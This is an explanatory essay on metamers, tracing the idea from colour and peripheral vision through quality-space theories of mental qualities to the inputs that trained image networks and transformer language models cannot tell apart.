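# Model metamers and the discrimination classes of trained neural networks

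## Physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart

Metamers are physically different stimuli that a given observer or system cannot tell apart. The term comes from colour science, where the standard example is a yellow light that looks identical to a mixture of red and green light. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from colour to texture, peripheral vision, hearing and touch, and then to artificial neural networks trained to recognise images and speech. In each case, if a system responds identically to two physically different stimuli, it has discarded the information that distinguishes them. A discrimination class is a set of inputs that a system does not tell apart, under a stated criterion for telling them apart.

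### From a whole spectrum to three numbers

Light entering the eye has a spectrum, which is the amount of energy at each wavelength. Colour vision in daylight starts with the cones, light-sensitive cells in the retina that come in three types. *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* (Stockman and Rider, 2023) gives the peak sensitivities of their three pigments as about 552, 530 and 417 nanometres.

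A cone's output depends only on the rate at which it absorbs light, a rule called univariance. *The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* gives the example of two single-wavelength lights, one at the receptor's peak wavelength and the other with twice the energy at a wavelength where the receptor is half as sensitive. Both produce the same response, so later stages of the visual system cannot tell from that response alone which light was present. One type of receptor therefore cannot distinguish colours by itself. With three types, any two spectra that produce the same three responses look the same.

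A toy eye makes the mechanism easy to follow. Suppose that light has energy in only four wavelength bands, b1 to b4, and that three sensors each add up two neighbouring bands:

- sensor 1 reads b1 + b2
- sensor 2 reads b2 + b3
- sensor 3 reads b3 + b4

The lights (2, 3, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 3, 2) differ in every band, but both give the readings (5, 5, 5). Subtracting the first from the second leaves (1, −1, 1, −1). Each sensor adds a 1 to a −1 and gets zero, so adding any multiple of this difference to a light leaves all three readings unchanged. Every light of the form (2 + t, 3 − t, 2 + t, 3 − t) therefore gives (5, 5, 5), from (0, 5, 0, 5) to (5, 0, 5, 0). Going past either end would require negative energy.

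The invisible differences form the null space of the sensors, which here has one dimension because three independent sensors read four bands. The null space of the human eye is much larger. If the spectrum is sampled every 5 nanometres from 380 to 780, a light is a list of 81 numbers, and three cone types leave 78 independent directions in which it can change without affecting the cones, provided, again, that no energy goes negative.

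### Different observers, different metamers

Whether two lights are metamers depends on the observer. The lights (2, 3, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 3, 2) are metamers for those three sensors. The table adds a third light and two more observers, one without sensor 2 and the other a camera whose channels measure b1, b2 and b3 + b4.

| Light | Three sensors | Sensor 2 missing | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 2, 3) | (5, 5, 5) | (5, 5) | (2, 3, 5) |
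| (3, 2, 3, 2) | (5, 5, 5) | (5, 5) | (3, 2, 5) |
| (2, 3, 4, 1) | (5, 7, 5) | (5, 5) | (2, 3, 5) |

The observer with a missing sensor cannot tell any of the three lights apart. It keeps every metamer of the full toy eye and gains new ones. Many colour-blind people similarly have two normal cone types and lack the third, so they need only two adjustable lights to match any light, whereas other people need three. The camera distinguishes the first two lights, which are metamers for the toy eye, but not the first and third, which the toy eye can tell apart. Neither device is therefore simply better than the other, and the metamers of one are a poor guide to those of the other.

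People with normal colour vision also differ somewhat from one another. The lens and a yellow pigment in the centre of the retina filter light before it reaches the cones. Stockman and Rider note that the density of both varies from person to person, so two people looking at the same scene may make different colour matches.

Two painted surfaces can match in colour under one lamp and differ under another. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* reports that light in natural surroundings varies enough with direction for people to distinguish most pairs of surfaces that would match under a single light source. Colour metamers are therefore more of a practical problem for printers and textile makers than for people in natural surroundings. *The Demands of Geometry on Color Vision* describes the metameric pairs used in laboratories as rare in natural images.

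### Inferring what a sense discards

Colour scientists worked out that vision reduces light to three numbers long before anyone could measure a cone. According to *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026), Isaac Newton noted that a mixture of wavelengths can produce the same colour as a single one. Thomas Young proposed three types of receptor in 1802, and James Clerk Maxwell tested the proposal around 1860. Maxwell's observers, chiefly his wife and himself, adjusted the intensities of three spectral lights until the mixture matched a constant daylight (Wandell, Goossens and Brainard, 2024, *Deriving the cone fundamentals*). In such experiments, the match to a sum of two lights is the sum of their matches, so a modest set of measurements predicts the match for any light.

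Maxwell also had to answer the physicist David Brewster, who held that colour was a physical property of light and that lights of the same colour were physically alike. Maxwell put a coloured filter between the eye and two lights that looked the same, and they could then look different, which would be impossible if the lights were physically identical. In the toy eye, a filter that halves the first band turns the two matching lights into (1, 3, 2, 3) and (1.5, 2, 3, 2), and the readings become (4, 5, 5) and (3.5, 5, 5).

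One limit of the method is that matches show which differences a system loses, but not which sensors are responsible. If sensor 1 of the toy eye were replaced with one that reads b1 + 2·b2 + b3, the sum of the old sensors 1 and 2, exactly the same lights would be metamers. For the same reason, as Wandell and colleagues explain, Maxwell's data determined the cones' sensitivities only up to a linear transformation, and researchers needed further evidence, much of it from colour-blind observers, to settle them.

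Matches also do not show how stimuli look. Two lights that match generally still match when their surroundings change, even though the change alters how both look. Even a complete list of metamers would not show whether a given blue is more like green or more like red, a point that Broderick and colleagues make about metamer experiments in general.

### Textures and the edge of vision

The eye also discards spatial detail, most of all away from the centre of gaze. A reader looking at one word on a page can make out few of the words around it, though the page does not look blurred. One explanation is that peripheral vision keeps a statistical summary of each region but loses the exact arrangement of features. The summary might include how much contrast the region has at each orientation and how edges at neighbouring positions are correlated.

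Metamers can test whether a model discards information that people use. The experimenter computes the model's summary of a photograph, starts from an image of random noise, and adjusts the noise step by step until its summary matches the photograph's. The resulting image matches the photograph in everything the model retains and is close to random in everything else. If the model discards only what people discard, people should not notice the difference between the two images.

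Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli carried out such a test in 2011. Their model averaged texture statistics over regions that grow in proportion to their distance from the centre of gaze. The scale is the ratio of a region's width to that distance, so at a scale of 0.5, a region 10 degrees from the centre is 5 degrees wide. The larger the scale, the more information the model discards. Observers could no longer tell the synthesized images apart once the scale was reduced to about 0.5, which fits the size of the regions that nerve cells respond to in V2, the second visual area of the cortex. Several researchers later treated the result as an account of what peripheral vision is like to experience.

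Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, pointed to a gap in this argument. The observers in the 2011 study compared synthesized images only with each other and never saw the original photographs. Two synthesized images can look the same as each other but different from the original. Wallis and colleagues therefore showed eight people three images in a row, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out. When the comparison included originals, everyone did well above chance at a scale of 0.5. The estimated scale at which people stopped noticing the difference was 0.36 for photographs dominated by texture, such as grass or gravel, and 0.22 for photographs with faces, text or buildings. The second figure is extrapolated, because people could still spot the synthesized images at 0.25, the smallest scale the team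 could produce.

The lower figure counts against the model. If the visual system averaged over the same fixed regions for every picture, the model would have to produce metamers for every picture, and the hardest picture would set the limit. That limit is at least as small as the regions in V1, the area before V2, so the link between V2 and the look of a scene does not hold for this model. Wallis and colleagues suspect that the model needs to account for the grouping of edges into objects. They concede that some other set of statistics might still succeed at the larger scale.

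Broderick and colleagues have since traced much of the gap between the two kinds of comparison to how experimenters make the images. They used two simpler statistics, local brightness and local contrast energy. For contrast energy, people stopped noticing a difference at a scale of about 0.07 when they compared an original with a synthesized image, and at about 0.25 when they compared two images synthesized from noise. The second figure fell to about 0.11 when the synthesis started from other photographs, though only one observer, a member of the team, made those comparisons. A photograph has a huge set of metamers for a given model, and always starting from noise produces only a narrow range of them, which happen to look alike to people. Anyone who synthesizes metamers for a neural network faces the same problem.

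### Thresholds

The toy eye fails to distinguish two lights only when they give identical readings. People can also miss a small difference because responses in the nervous system are noisy. Psychologists measure this limit with the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest difference between two stimuli that an observer can detect on a set share of trials, often 75 per cent.

Identity of readings is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, so stimuli can be sorted into separate classes by their readings. Being indistinguishable because of a difference below the JND is not transitive. Suppose an observer has a JND of 2 units of brightness and sees three lamps at 10, 11 and 12 units. The observer cannot reliably tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but can tell the first from the third. The lamps therefore cannot be sorted so that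 two lamps share a class exactly when the observer cannot tell them apart. Experiments on people always involve noise, so a failure to discriminate does not by itself show that the information is gone.

### Neural networks and their invariances

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The toy eye is a very small network in which sensor 1 is a unit with weights 1, 1, 0 and 0.

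Larger networks arrange their units in a sequence of groups, and the activations of one group become the input of the next. A stage is a point in this sequence at which an experimenter can read the activations. The first stage of an image network receives the brightness values of the pixels. In a network that sorts images into categories, the last stage usually has one unit per category, and the category with the highest activation is the output label, such as "dog" or "teapot". Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps over many examples to reduce the network's errors. People have often labeled these examples, but some training methods don't need labels.

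An invariance is a change of input that leaves a system's state or output the same. Adding (1, −1, 1, −1) to a light is an invariance of the toy eye, and every pair of metamers corresponds to an invariance. Recognition depends on invariances, because a system must give the same answer for a chair seen from several angles and under several lamps, or for a word spoken in many voices. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, add that invariances can only accumulate in a network where each stage takes its input from the one before. If two inputs produce the same activations at one stage, no later stage can separate them.

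Training rewards correct labels but does not specify which other changes the network should ignore, so the changes it ignores may differ from those people ignore. Researchers can read every activation in a network, which they cannot do in a brain, so they can directly synthesize metamers for a chosen stage. They must still decide what counts as a match. Kamao and colleagues observe that some metamer studies test whether two stimuli look the same, while others test only whether they receive the same category. A photograph of a terrier and one of a poodle match only in the second sense.

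Researchers can use these methods to test which inputs a trained network fails to tell apart and how closely its failures resemble those of people. The results also bear on a question in philosophy. According to quality-space theory, the quality of seeing red is determined by its place in an ordering derived from what the perceiver can discriminate. A trained network also discriminates, in some sense, and it is an open question whether its pattern of successes and failures is evidence about any qualities it might have.

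## How quality-space theory builds mental qualities from discrimination

A mental quality is the property of a perceptual state, such as the red of seeing red, by which a perceiver tells one stimulus property from others. Mental qualities are hard to describe one at a time, and some philosophers have concluded that nobody can describe them to a person who has never had them. It is easier to describe how they relate to each other. For example, someone who has never seen orange learns something from hearing that it is more like red than like green. A quality space is an ordering of all the mental qualities of one sense by their relations to one another.

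Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. Quine used quality spaces in the middle of the twentieth century. Most recent versions derive the relations between mental qualities from people's judgments about their own experiences. The philosopher David Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, derives them from tests of which stimuli a perceiver can tell apart.

### Building the space

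Rosenthal's premise is that a perceiver can discriminate two stimuli only if they elicit different mental qualities, because otherwise the perceiver would have nothing to tell them apart by. The stimuli a person can discriminate are therefore evidence about the qualities that person can have.

The experimenter finds the smallest differences between qualities by looking for just noticeable differences. Rosenthal calls two stimuli just noticeably different for a person at a given time if the person can tell them apart but would take them to be the same if they were physically any closer. The experimenter can start with any colour, change it in tiny physical steps until the person notices, and then repeat the process from the new colour. Colours vary in more than one way, so the steps branch out. For human vision, they fill a three-dimensional space of hue, saturation and brightness. The space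 has an edge where a further change produces something the person cannot perceive at all.

This procedure yields a map of discriminable stimuli. Since every discrimination requires a difference in quality, Rosenthal derives the map of qualities from the map of stimuli. Young, Keller and Rosenthal (2014), in *Quality-space theory in olfaction*, describe this as an inference to the best explanation. The theorist posits mental qualities as whatever psychological properties make the observed discriminations possible, and does not check the two maps against each other.

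A small example suggests that tests on pairs of stimuli can put experiences in order, although the philosopher Holger Lyre has objected that they cannot. Suppose a person confuses each of five greys, A to E, only with its immediate neighbours. The confused pairs are then AB, BC, CD and DE, and the only orders that keep the greys in each pair next to each other are A to E and its reverse.

The reverse sequence raises the old puzzle of whether one person's red could be another person's green without anyone finding out. If a space were perfectly symmetrical, discrimination would not show which end was which. Young and colleagues answer that the space of every known sense is asymmetrical. Even the greys are asymmetrical, because the lightest shade in a scene tends to look pure white. On their view, swapping the qualities would change which stimuli a person can discriminate, so tests would reveal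 the swap.

The number of just noticeable differences between two stimuli also measures how similar the corresponding qualities are. Suppose the smallest increase in brightness an observer can notice is 10 per cent. Going from 100 units to 200 then takes a little over seven steps, while going from 1,000 to 1,100 takes one. The physical difference is 100 units in both cases, but the first pair of qualities is much less alike. Qualities from different senses, such as colours and musical tones, belong to different spaces. People can always tell a sight from a sound, so no series of just noticeable differences connects the two.

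The resulting space describes one person at one time. People differ in what they can discriminate, and Rosenthal accepts that they therefore differ in the range of mental qualities they can have. With practice a person can learn to make finer discriminations, which adds qualities to the space.

The philosopher Ned Block doubts the premise that discrimination requires different qualities. Two guitar strings tuned very slightly apart can sound the same when plucked separately. When plucked together, they produce beats, a pulsing in loudness caused by interference between their sound waves. The listener can then tell that the strings differ, although their pitches don't sound different. Similarly, people can see a border between two adjacent colour samples that they could not distinguish if there were a small gap between them.

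A tester can avoid both effects by playing the tones one after the other and separating the samples. Rosenthal treats other special effects the same way, such as when a grey banana looks yellow. The case of the strings is also consistent with a weaker version of the premise, since the listener hears the pulsing and so some mental quality has changed. But the discrimination does not show that the changed quality is pitch, and a tester who assumed it was would put two pitches in the space where the listener hears only one.

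### Why Rosenthal does not ask people about similarity

Austen Clark developed the main alternative in *Sensory Qualities* (1993) and *A Theory of Sentience* (2000). He defines the space by similarities among the qualities themselves, without mentioning stimuli. As Rosenthal describes the method, a researcher presents samples in threes and asks whether the first is more like the second or the third. The researcher then uses multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique, to look for an arrangement of points in which more similar samples lie closer together. Clark places each quality by its similarity to all the others, whereas Rosenthal identifies each by its barely discriminable neighbours.

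Clark considered measuring similarity by counting just noticeable differences, but decided against it because the steps can vary in size. Two pairs of colours might each span ten steps without being equally dissimilar. Rosenthal answers that this variation is minor compared with the problems with any other measure of similarity.

His main complaint about similarity judgments is that an experimenter can present the same light repeatedly but cannot ensure that it elicits the same quality each time. The only independent check on a report about a quality is to test what the person can discriminate. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people judge objects better than they judge their own experiences. Participants found it harder to match colours by subjective appearance than to match the colours of objects, and they were slower and less accurate at it.

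Rosenthal also doubts that relative similarity always has a clear meaning. Orange is more like red than like green, but it is hard to say whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. Animals cannot answer such questions, though researchers can find an animal's just noticeable differences by training it to respond differently to two stimuli. Clark suggested that researchers might infer similarities from how often an animal confuses stimuli, but Rosenthal thinks those rates are unlikely to be robust enough.

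These arguments show that judgments of similarity are an unreliable basis for a space, but not that step counts measure the same thing. If the count put red closer to turquoise while nearly everyone found it closer to forest green, Rosenthal would have to accept the count, and Clark could reply that it no longer measured how alike the colours look. The disagreement matters less in practice than in theory, because building a space one just noticeable difference at a time would take so long that Rosenthal recommends multidimensional scaling as a shortcut. He offers his own procedure as an account of what mental qualities are.

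### Qualities without consciousness

People can discriminate stimuli that they report not seeing. In masking experiments, a second stimulus, the mask, keeps people from consciously seeing the one before it. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, cites results in which people guessed the colours of such hidden stimuli with more than 80 per cent accuracy. He relies most on a 2014 experiment by Liam Norman and colleagues, in which a hidden stimulus affected how people responded to the visible mask when the two had the same surface colour. Rosenthal infers that the conscious and unconscious perceptions shared a mental quality, since they matched with respect to colour.

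If mental qualities are the properties that make discrimination possible, unconscious discrimination requires unconscious qualities. A critic can instead attribute unconscious discrimination to brain processing that does not count as mental. Rosenthal replies that such processing could explain conscious discrimination just as well, so conscious qualities would not be needed to explain it. This reply is suggestive but not decisive, because conscious and unconscious discrimination might rely on different mechanisms even if one mechanism could explain both. Rosenthal's explanation is still simpler, since it uses one kind of property for both cases.

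The drawback of this simplicity is that a quality space does not show which perceptual states are conscious, or whether any are. Young and colleagues say that the difference between conscious and unconscious perception needs a separate theory. Rosenthal favours a higher-order theory, on which a state is conscious when a person is aware of being in it, though he thinks that quality spaces can be combined with other explanations. He treats a sincere report as the best evidence that a person's state is conscious. A quality space for any other system that discriminates, including an artificial network, would also leave open whether any of its states are conscious.

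Rosenthal uses the quality space to describe conscious experience once it occurs. On his account, what it is like to see red is just how things seem when one sees a red object. Seeing a red object involves discriminating its colour from others, so the place of red in the space also specifies how the object consciously appears.

### Metamers and chains of matches

Quality-space theory assigns the same mental quality to metamers, such as the toy eye's lights (2, 3, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 3, 2). The theory builds its space from discrimination, so metamers occupy the same place in it. Young and colleagues point out that a space built from physical measurements would separate them. Rosenthal writes that metamerism is "not a problem", because metamers have the same relations to neighbouring stimuli.

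Metamers complicate the definition of a just noticeable difference, which refers to stimuli being "physically any closer". Adding 0.1 to every band of (2, 3, 2, 3) changes the toy eye's readings, but replacing the light with its metamer does not, even though the metamer is physically much further from the original. So physically closer lights are not always harder to tell apart. The experimenter has to vary a light along a chosen path and find where the observer first notices a change.

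A harder problem comes from chains such as the earlier lamps at 10, 11 and 12 units, here called A, B and C. An observer with a just noticeable difference of 2 units can tell A from C but cannot tell B from either. *Triangulating How Things Look* describes a shopper named Jonah who cannot tell two red paint chips apart and infers that they look exactly the same. If that inference were always sound, A and B would elicit the same quality, and so would B and C. A and C would then also elicit the same quality, which contradicts Rosenthal's premise because the observer can tell them apart.

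One of these steps must be wrong, and the obvious candidate is Jonah's inference. Rosenthal's premise is only that if a person can tell two stimuli apart, the stimuli elicit different qualities. It doesn't follow that stimuli the person can't tell apart elicit the same quality. But the treatment of metamers seems to need a guarantee of this kind, so the theory requires a way to distinguish metamers from neighbouring members of a chain.

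Nelson Goodman proposed in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) that two qualities are the same only if they match exactly the same things. The lamps at 10 and 11 units match each other, but a third lamp at 8.5 units matches only the one at 10, so the first two elicit different qualities. Two perfect metamers pass the test, since any light that matches one also matches the other. Under this criterion, sameness of quality is transitive again, and stimuli fall into separate classes.

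The classes can become extremely small, though. If the threshold is perfectly sharp and lamps of every brightness are available, even lamps at 10 and 10.01 units elicit different qualities, because a lamp at 8.005 units matches the lamp at 10 but not the one at 10.01. Every difference in brightness therefore produces a difference in quality. A perceiver would have far more qualities than direct comparison could reveal, and the experimenter would have to compare two lamps with every other lamp to establish that they elicit the same quality.

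Andrew Lee's *Modeling Mental Qualities* (2021) offers another way to handle chains. A standard quality space represents each quality by a point, but Lee uses a region because experiences differ in precision. A person may see an object as crimson when looking straight at it, but merely as red when it is at the edge of vision. The peripheral experience leaves open which shade of red the object has, so it corresponds to a larger region.

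Regions can overlap, and Lee uses the overlap to explain failures of discrimination. If the regions for two stimuli have nothing in common, the perceiver can be sure that the stimuli differ. If they partly overlap, the qualities are different but the perceiver cannot be sure about the stimuli. Lee defines the degree of overlap as the size of the shared part divided by the average size of the two regions. He then estimates the probability that a person will judge A and B the same, B and C the same, but A and C different:

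overlap(A, B) × overlap(B, C) × (1 − overlap(A, C))

Suppose that the qualities for the three lamps cover the ranges 9 to 11, 10 to 12 and 11 to 13. The first two ranges share half their length, as do the last two, while the first and third meet only at an endpoint. The formula gives a probability of ½ × ½ × 1, or one in four. Lee cautions that the formula may get only the order of the probabilities right, because noise and other factors also influence judgment.

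Rosenthal adapts this framework to the space of stimuli, where each region is a set of physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart. The lamp at 11 units belongs to one set with the lamp at 10 and to another with the lamp at 12, so the sets overlap. He carries the regions over to the space of qualities and accepts that qualities may overlap too. Lee, by contrast, holds that only mental qualities vary in precision and that the framework does not apply to the perceptible properties of objects.

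Overlapping regions avoid the explosion in the number of qualities that Goodman's criterion produces, but they also seem to leave no single answer about which quality the middle lamp elicits. Rosenthal accepts this. He thinks that people demand sharply separate qualities only because they identify a quality by how it seems to them, and that statistical boundaries are natural once we identify qualities by discrimination instead.

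An experiment by the philosopher Diana Raffman bears on how much people register when two things seem the same. As Rosenthal describes it, Raffman showed people pairs of adjacent coloured patches. Some pairs were identical and others differed by less than people could consciously notice, with the hue always shifting in the same direction. Whenever someone judged a pair to be the same, a disk appeared, and the person adjusted its colour to match the patches. The disk settings changed roughly in step with the hues of the patches, even though people had judged the patches in each pair to be the same.

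Rosenthal concludes that the patches elicited different qualities and that the difference was unconscious, although people saw the patches consciously. Another possibility is that the colours looked different, but too slightly for anyone to report. A person who says "same" is judging one noisy comparison, whereas a trend across many settings averages out much of the noise. On either reading, a judgement of "same" is poor evidence that two stimuli elicit the same quality.

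### Whether just noticeable differences exist

The construction relies on just noticeable differences, and some psychologists think there are none, at least in the traditional sense. Sanford and Halberda (2023), in *A Shared Intuitive (Mis)understanding of Psychophysical Law*, argue this from signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions under noise. The internal response to a stimulus varies from trial to trial. If one of two stimuli produces a slightly stronger response on average, it will produce the stronger response on slightly more than half of the trials. A person choosing between them will therefore do better than chance, however small the difference, as long as the nervous system registers it at all.

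Sanford and Halberda tested this prediction in *Successful Discrimination of Tiny Numerical Differences* by having more than 400 adults glance at two collections of dots and choose the larger. The adults performed above chance on every comparison, including 50 dots against 51, where they scored 51.3 per cent. Small studies can easily miss such an effect. A simple calculation suggests that it takes about 5,700 trials to distinguish a score of 51.3 per cent from guessing at the usual level of statistical significance.

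Rosenthal replies that the objection concerns an older notion, tied to nineteenth-century laws about how large a noticeable difference must be. He makes no claim about size in his construction. He needs only a statistical test for whether a person indicates that two stimuli are distinct but would stop doing so if they were any more alike.

This answers part of the objection. Sanford and Halberda acknowledge that most experimenters now use the term for a chosen level of performance, such as 75 per cent correct, and that this use does not imply a limit on perception. Rosenthal can adopt that use. But their argument is mainly about whether performance drops to chance, rather than about the size of noticeable differences. They deny that it does so at any point above the limits of physiology, so the boundary in Rosenthal's definition has to come from the percentage the experimenter picks.

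The choice of required score affects how many qualities a person has. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, lowering the score from 75 to 60 per cent makes each step about 2.7 times smaller. In a three-dimensional space such as colour, that gives roughly 19 times as many distinguishable places. The order of the stimuli along each dimension and their relative distances stay the same, because all the step counts grow by about the same factor.

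Rosenthal wants unconscious discrimination to count, and accepts guessing as evidence of it. If guesses barely better than chance also count, the 50 dots and the 51 dots elicit different qualities, and it becomes hard to say where the differences stop. He could try to avoid the choice by counting only differences that people consciously notice, but he would then have to exclude unconscious discrimination. Sanford and Halberda leave open whether consciousness has a threshold of this kind.

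## What it means for a network to be unable to tell two inputs apart

Whether a network can tell two inputs apart depends on where a researcher looks for a difference and on how close a match has to be. Three criteria cover most of the options:

- Under the exact criterion, a network cannot tell two inputs apart at a stage if every unit in that stage has the same activation for both.
- Under the tolerance criterion, it cannot tell them apart if the distance between the two sets of activations is no more than a set amount.
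- Under the decision criterion, it cannot tell them apart if both lead to the same final output, such as the label "dog".

### One unit, three answers

A single unit is enough to show how the criteria differ. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative:

h = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

The inputs (0.9, 0.6) and (0.2, 1.3) both give h = 0.5, so they belong to the same class under the exact criterion. So does every other input whose two values add up to 1.5. Inputs whose values add up to 1 or less all give h = 0 and form a much larger class.

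If x1 stays at 0.9 while x2 rises from 0.6 to 0.68 and then to 0.76, h rises from 0.50 to 0.58 and then to 0.66. With a tolerance of 0.1, the unit does not distinguish 0.50 from 0.58, or 0.58 from 0.66, but it does distinguish 0.50 from 0.66. This is the same kind of chain as the three lamps, and it prevents the tolerance criterion from sorting inputs into separate classes.

For the decision criterion, suppose the final output is "yes" when h is above 0.3 and "no" otherwise. All three values of h give "yes", so the inputs belong to one class. The table compares some pairs of values.

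| Values of h | Exact | Tolerance of 0.1 | Decision at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | same | same | same |
| 0.50 and 0.58 | different | same | same |
| 0.50 and 0.66 | different | different | same |
| 0.28 and 0.32 | different | same | different |

An exact match guarantees a match under the other two criteria, but neither of those two guarantees the other, as the last two rows show. Two inputs can have very similar activations and still fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold.

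Goodman's criterion, under which two things are the same only if they match exactly the same things, would break up the chain, as it did with the lamps. It separates any two different values of h, because adding 0.1 to the larger gives a value that matches the larger but not the smaller. The resulting classes are the same as those of the exact criterion, so the tolerance has no effect on them. This result depends on which inputs are available for comparison. If 0.50 and 0.58 were the only values that occurred, they would match the same things and share a class.

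### What later stages can and cannot separate

In a feedforward network, each stage takes its input only from the one before. If two inputs produce identical activations at one stage, they also produce identical activations at every later stage and get the same label, because the later stages perform the same calculations on the same numbers. Random noise in the later stages would not make the inputs distinguishable, because any given output would be as likely for one input as for the other.

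In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define a series of sets for a classifier, each containing the inputs that match a given input at one stage of processing. Inputs with the same activations at some stage also get the same final scores for the categories, and inputs with the same scores get the same label. The sets usually grow from one stage to the next. For example, a network might give one picture a 90 per cent probability of showing a dog and another 60 per cent, and label both "dog".

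The argument fails if information can bypass the stage. ResNet50, a widely used image network, has residual connections, which carry activations around a group of units and add them to the group's output. If a researcher matched only the units inside the group, differences between the inputs could still reach later stages through the residual connection. Feather and colleagues therefore synthesized metamers only at stages where all the branches had rejoined.

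Matches within a tolerance do not have to persist. If the next unit multiplies h by 10, the values 0.50 and 0.58 become 5.0 and 5.8, which differ by much more than a tolerance of 0.1. *TIDE* (2026) describes something similar in a version of the language model Llama with about a billion weights. For some pairs of words or word pieces, the activations stayed close through most of the network and moved apart only in the last few stages.

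Part of such a change can come from the overall scale of the activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) measured the distances between the most similar pairs of texts at each stage of several language models. The distances tended to grow from stage to stage, roughly in proportion to the size of the activations.

A tolerance has to be set relative to the scale of the activations. An engineer could multiply every activation at a stage by 10 and divide the next stage's weights by 10, which would make all distances at that stage ten times as large without changing any label. One solution is to divide the distance by the size of the reference stimulus's activations, as Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, a study of networks that process nodes joined by links.

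### Why a small stage must have metamers

Exact metamers must exist wherever a stage is much smaller than the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A late stage of ResNet50 has 2,048 units. At 8 bits per image value, there are 2^1,204,224 possible images. At 32 bits per activation, the stage has at most 2^65,536 possible states. There are more images than states, so some images must produce the same state.

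Nearly all images have an exact metamer. The number of images that produce a state no other image produces cannot exceed the number of states, so at most one image in 2^1,138,688 has no exact metamer.

This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it also applies to an untrained network. It doesn't show what the metamers look like. Most possible images are meaningless noise, and the stage has more than enough states for every photograph ever taken to have its own.

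The metamers might look the same to people. If no value in a photograph is at the maximum, we can leave each value alone or raise it by one step out of 255, which produces 2 to the power 150,528 images that people would find practically impossible to tell apart. These images still outnumber the states, so some of them must be exact metamers of each other. Researchers have to synthesize metamers to find out whether a network also fails to distinguish images that look different to people.

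In a related calculation, Xu and colleagues count the independent directions in which an image can change slightly with almost no effect on the stage's activations. They use the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each activation responds to a tiny change in each input value. Its rank is the number of independent directions that affect the activations, so they subtract the rank from the number of input values. For the late stage of ResNet50, the rank cannot exceed 2,048, so at least 148,480 directions have almost no effect.

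These directions correspond to the null space of the toy eye, except that in most networks they vary from input to input. For the unit h, the rank is one wherever the output is above zero, so the only such direction is to raise x1 and lower x2 by the same amount. Where the output is zero, the rank is also zero, and small changes in either input have no effect. Replacing negative values with zero is called ReLU, and it can add directions in this way whenever it sets a unit's output to zero.

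### Language models that separate every prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer language model almost surely gives different prompts different internal states. This seems to conflict with the idea that a network can be unable to tell two inputs apart. A function that never gives two different inputs the same result is called injective.

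A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each stage, the model has a list of activations for every token. In the models the theorem covers, each list depends only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's list can therefore reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token. According to the theorem, two different prompts almost surely have different lists for their last tokens at the final stage.

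The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- The initial weights come from a random distribution with a density, such as a bell curve, so no exact value has a positive probability.
- Training consists of a finite number of small adjustments to the weights, called gradient steps.
- Every operation in the network is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness which means that a power series reproduces the operation exactly near any point.
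- Weights and activations are real numbers with unlimited precision.

A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a unit computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 and can only receive the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Two of these inputs give the same result only if w1 = 0, w2 = 0, w1 = w2 or w1 = −w2. On a graph with w1 on one axis and w2 on the other, these conditions are four lines. A randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on any of them, so the unit almost surely gives a different result for each of the four inputs.

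Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts for a transformer and treat the distance between their final states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts, for example by making the network copy information into the last state from the first position where the prompts differ. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that fail to separate at least one pair also form a set with no volume.

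It remains to show that training does not move the weights onto one of these sets. A gradient step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into a region with zero volume. The probability that the weights lie in one of these sets therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps.

The smoothness assumption matters because a ReLU can cause collisions for a large range of weights. If the tiny unit computes max(0, w1·x1 + w2·x2 − 1) instead, any two positive weights that add up to less than 1 give zero for all four inputs. Randomly chosen weights can easily fall in that range. ResNet50 uses ReLUs, but all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth functions.

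The restriction to a finite set of prompts also matters. If x1 and x2 could be any real numbers, the linear unit would merge whole lines of inputs whatever its weights. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly points out that the components of transformers are not injective when they receive arbitrary numbers.

If the theorem described real models exactly, each prompt would be the only member of its class. No two prompts would be exact metamers, however similarly a model responded to them, so the exact criterion would be of little use for studying these models.

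### The effect of finite precision

The theorem assumes unlimited precision and the counting argument assumes a limited number of bits, so they do not contradict each other. A similar proof might work for an image network made of smooth functions, because digital images, like text inputs, are finite in number, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

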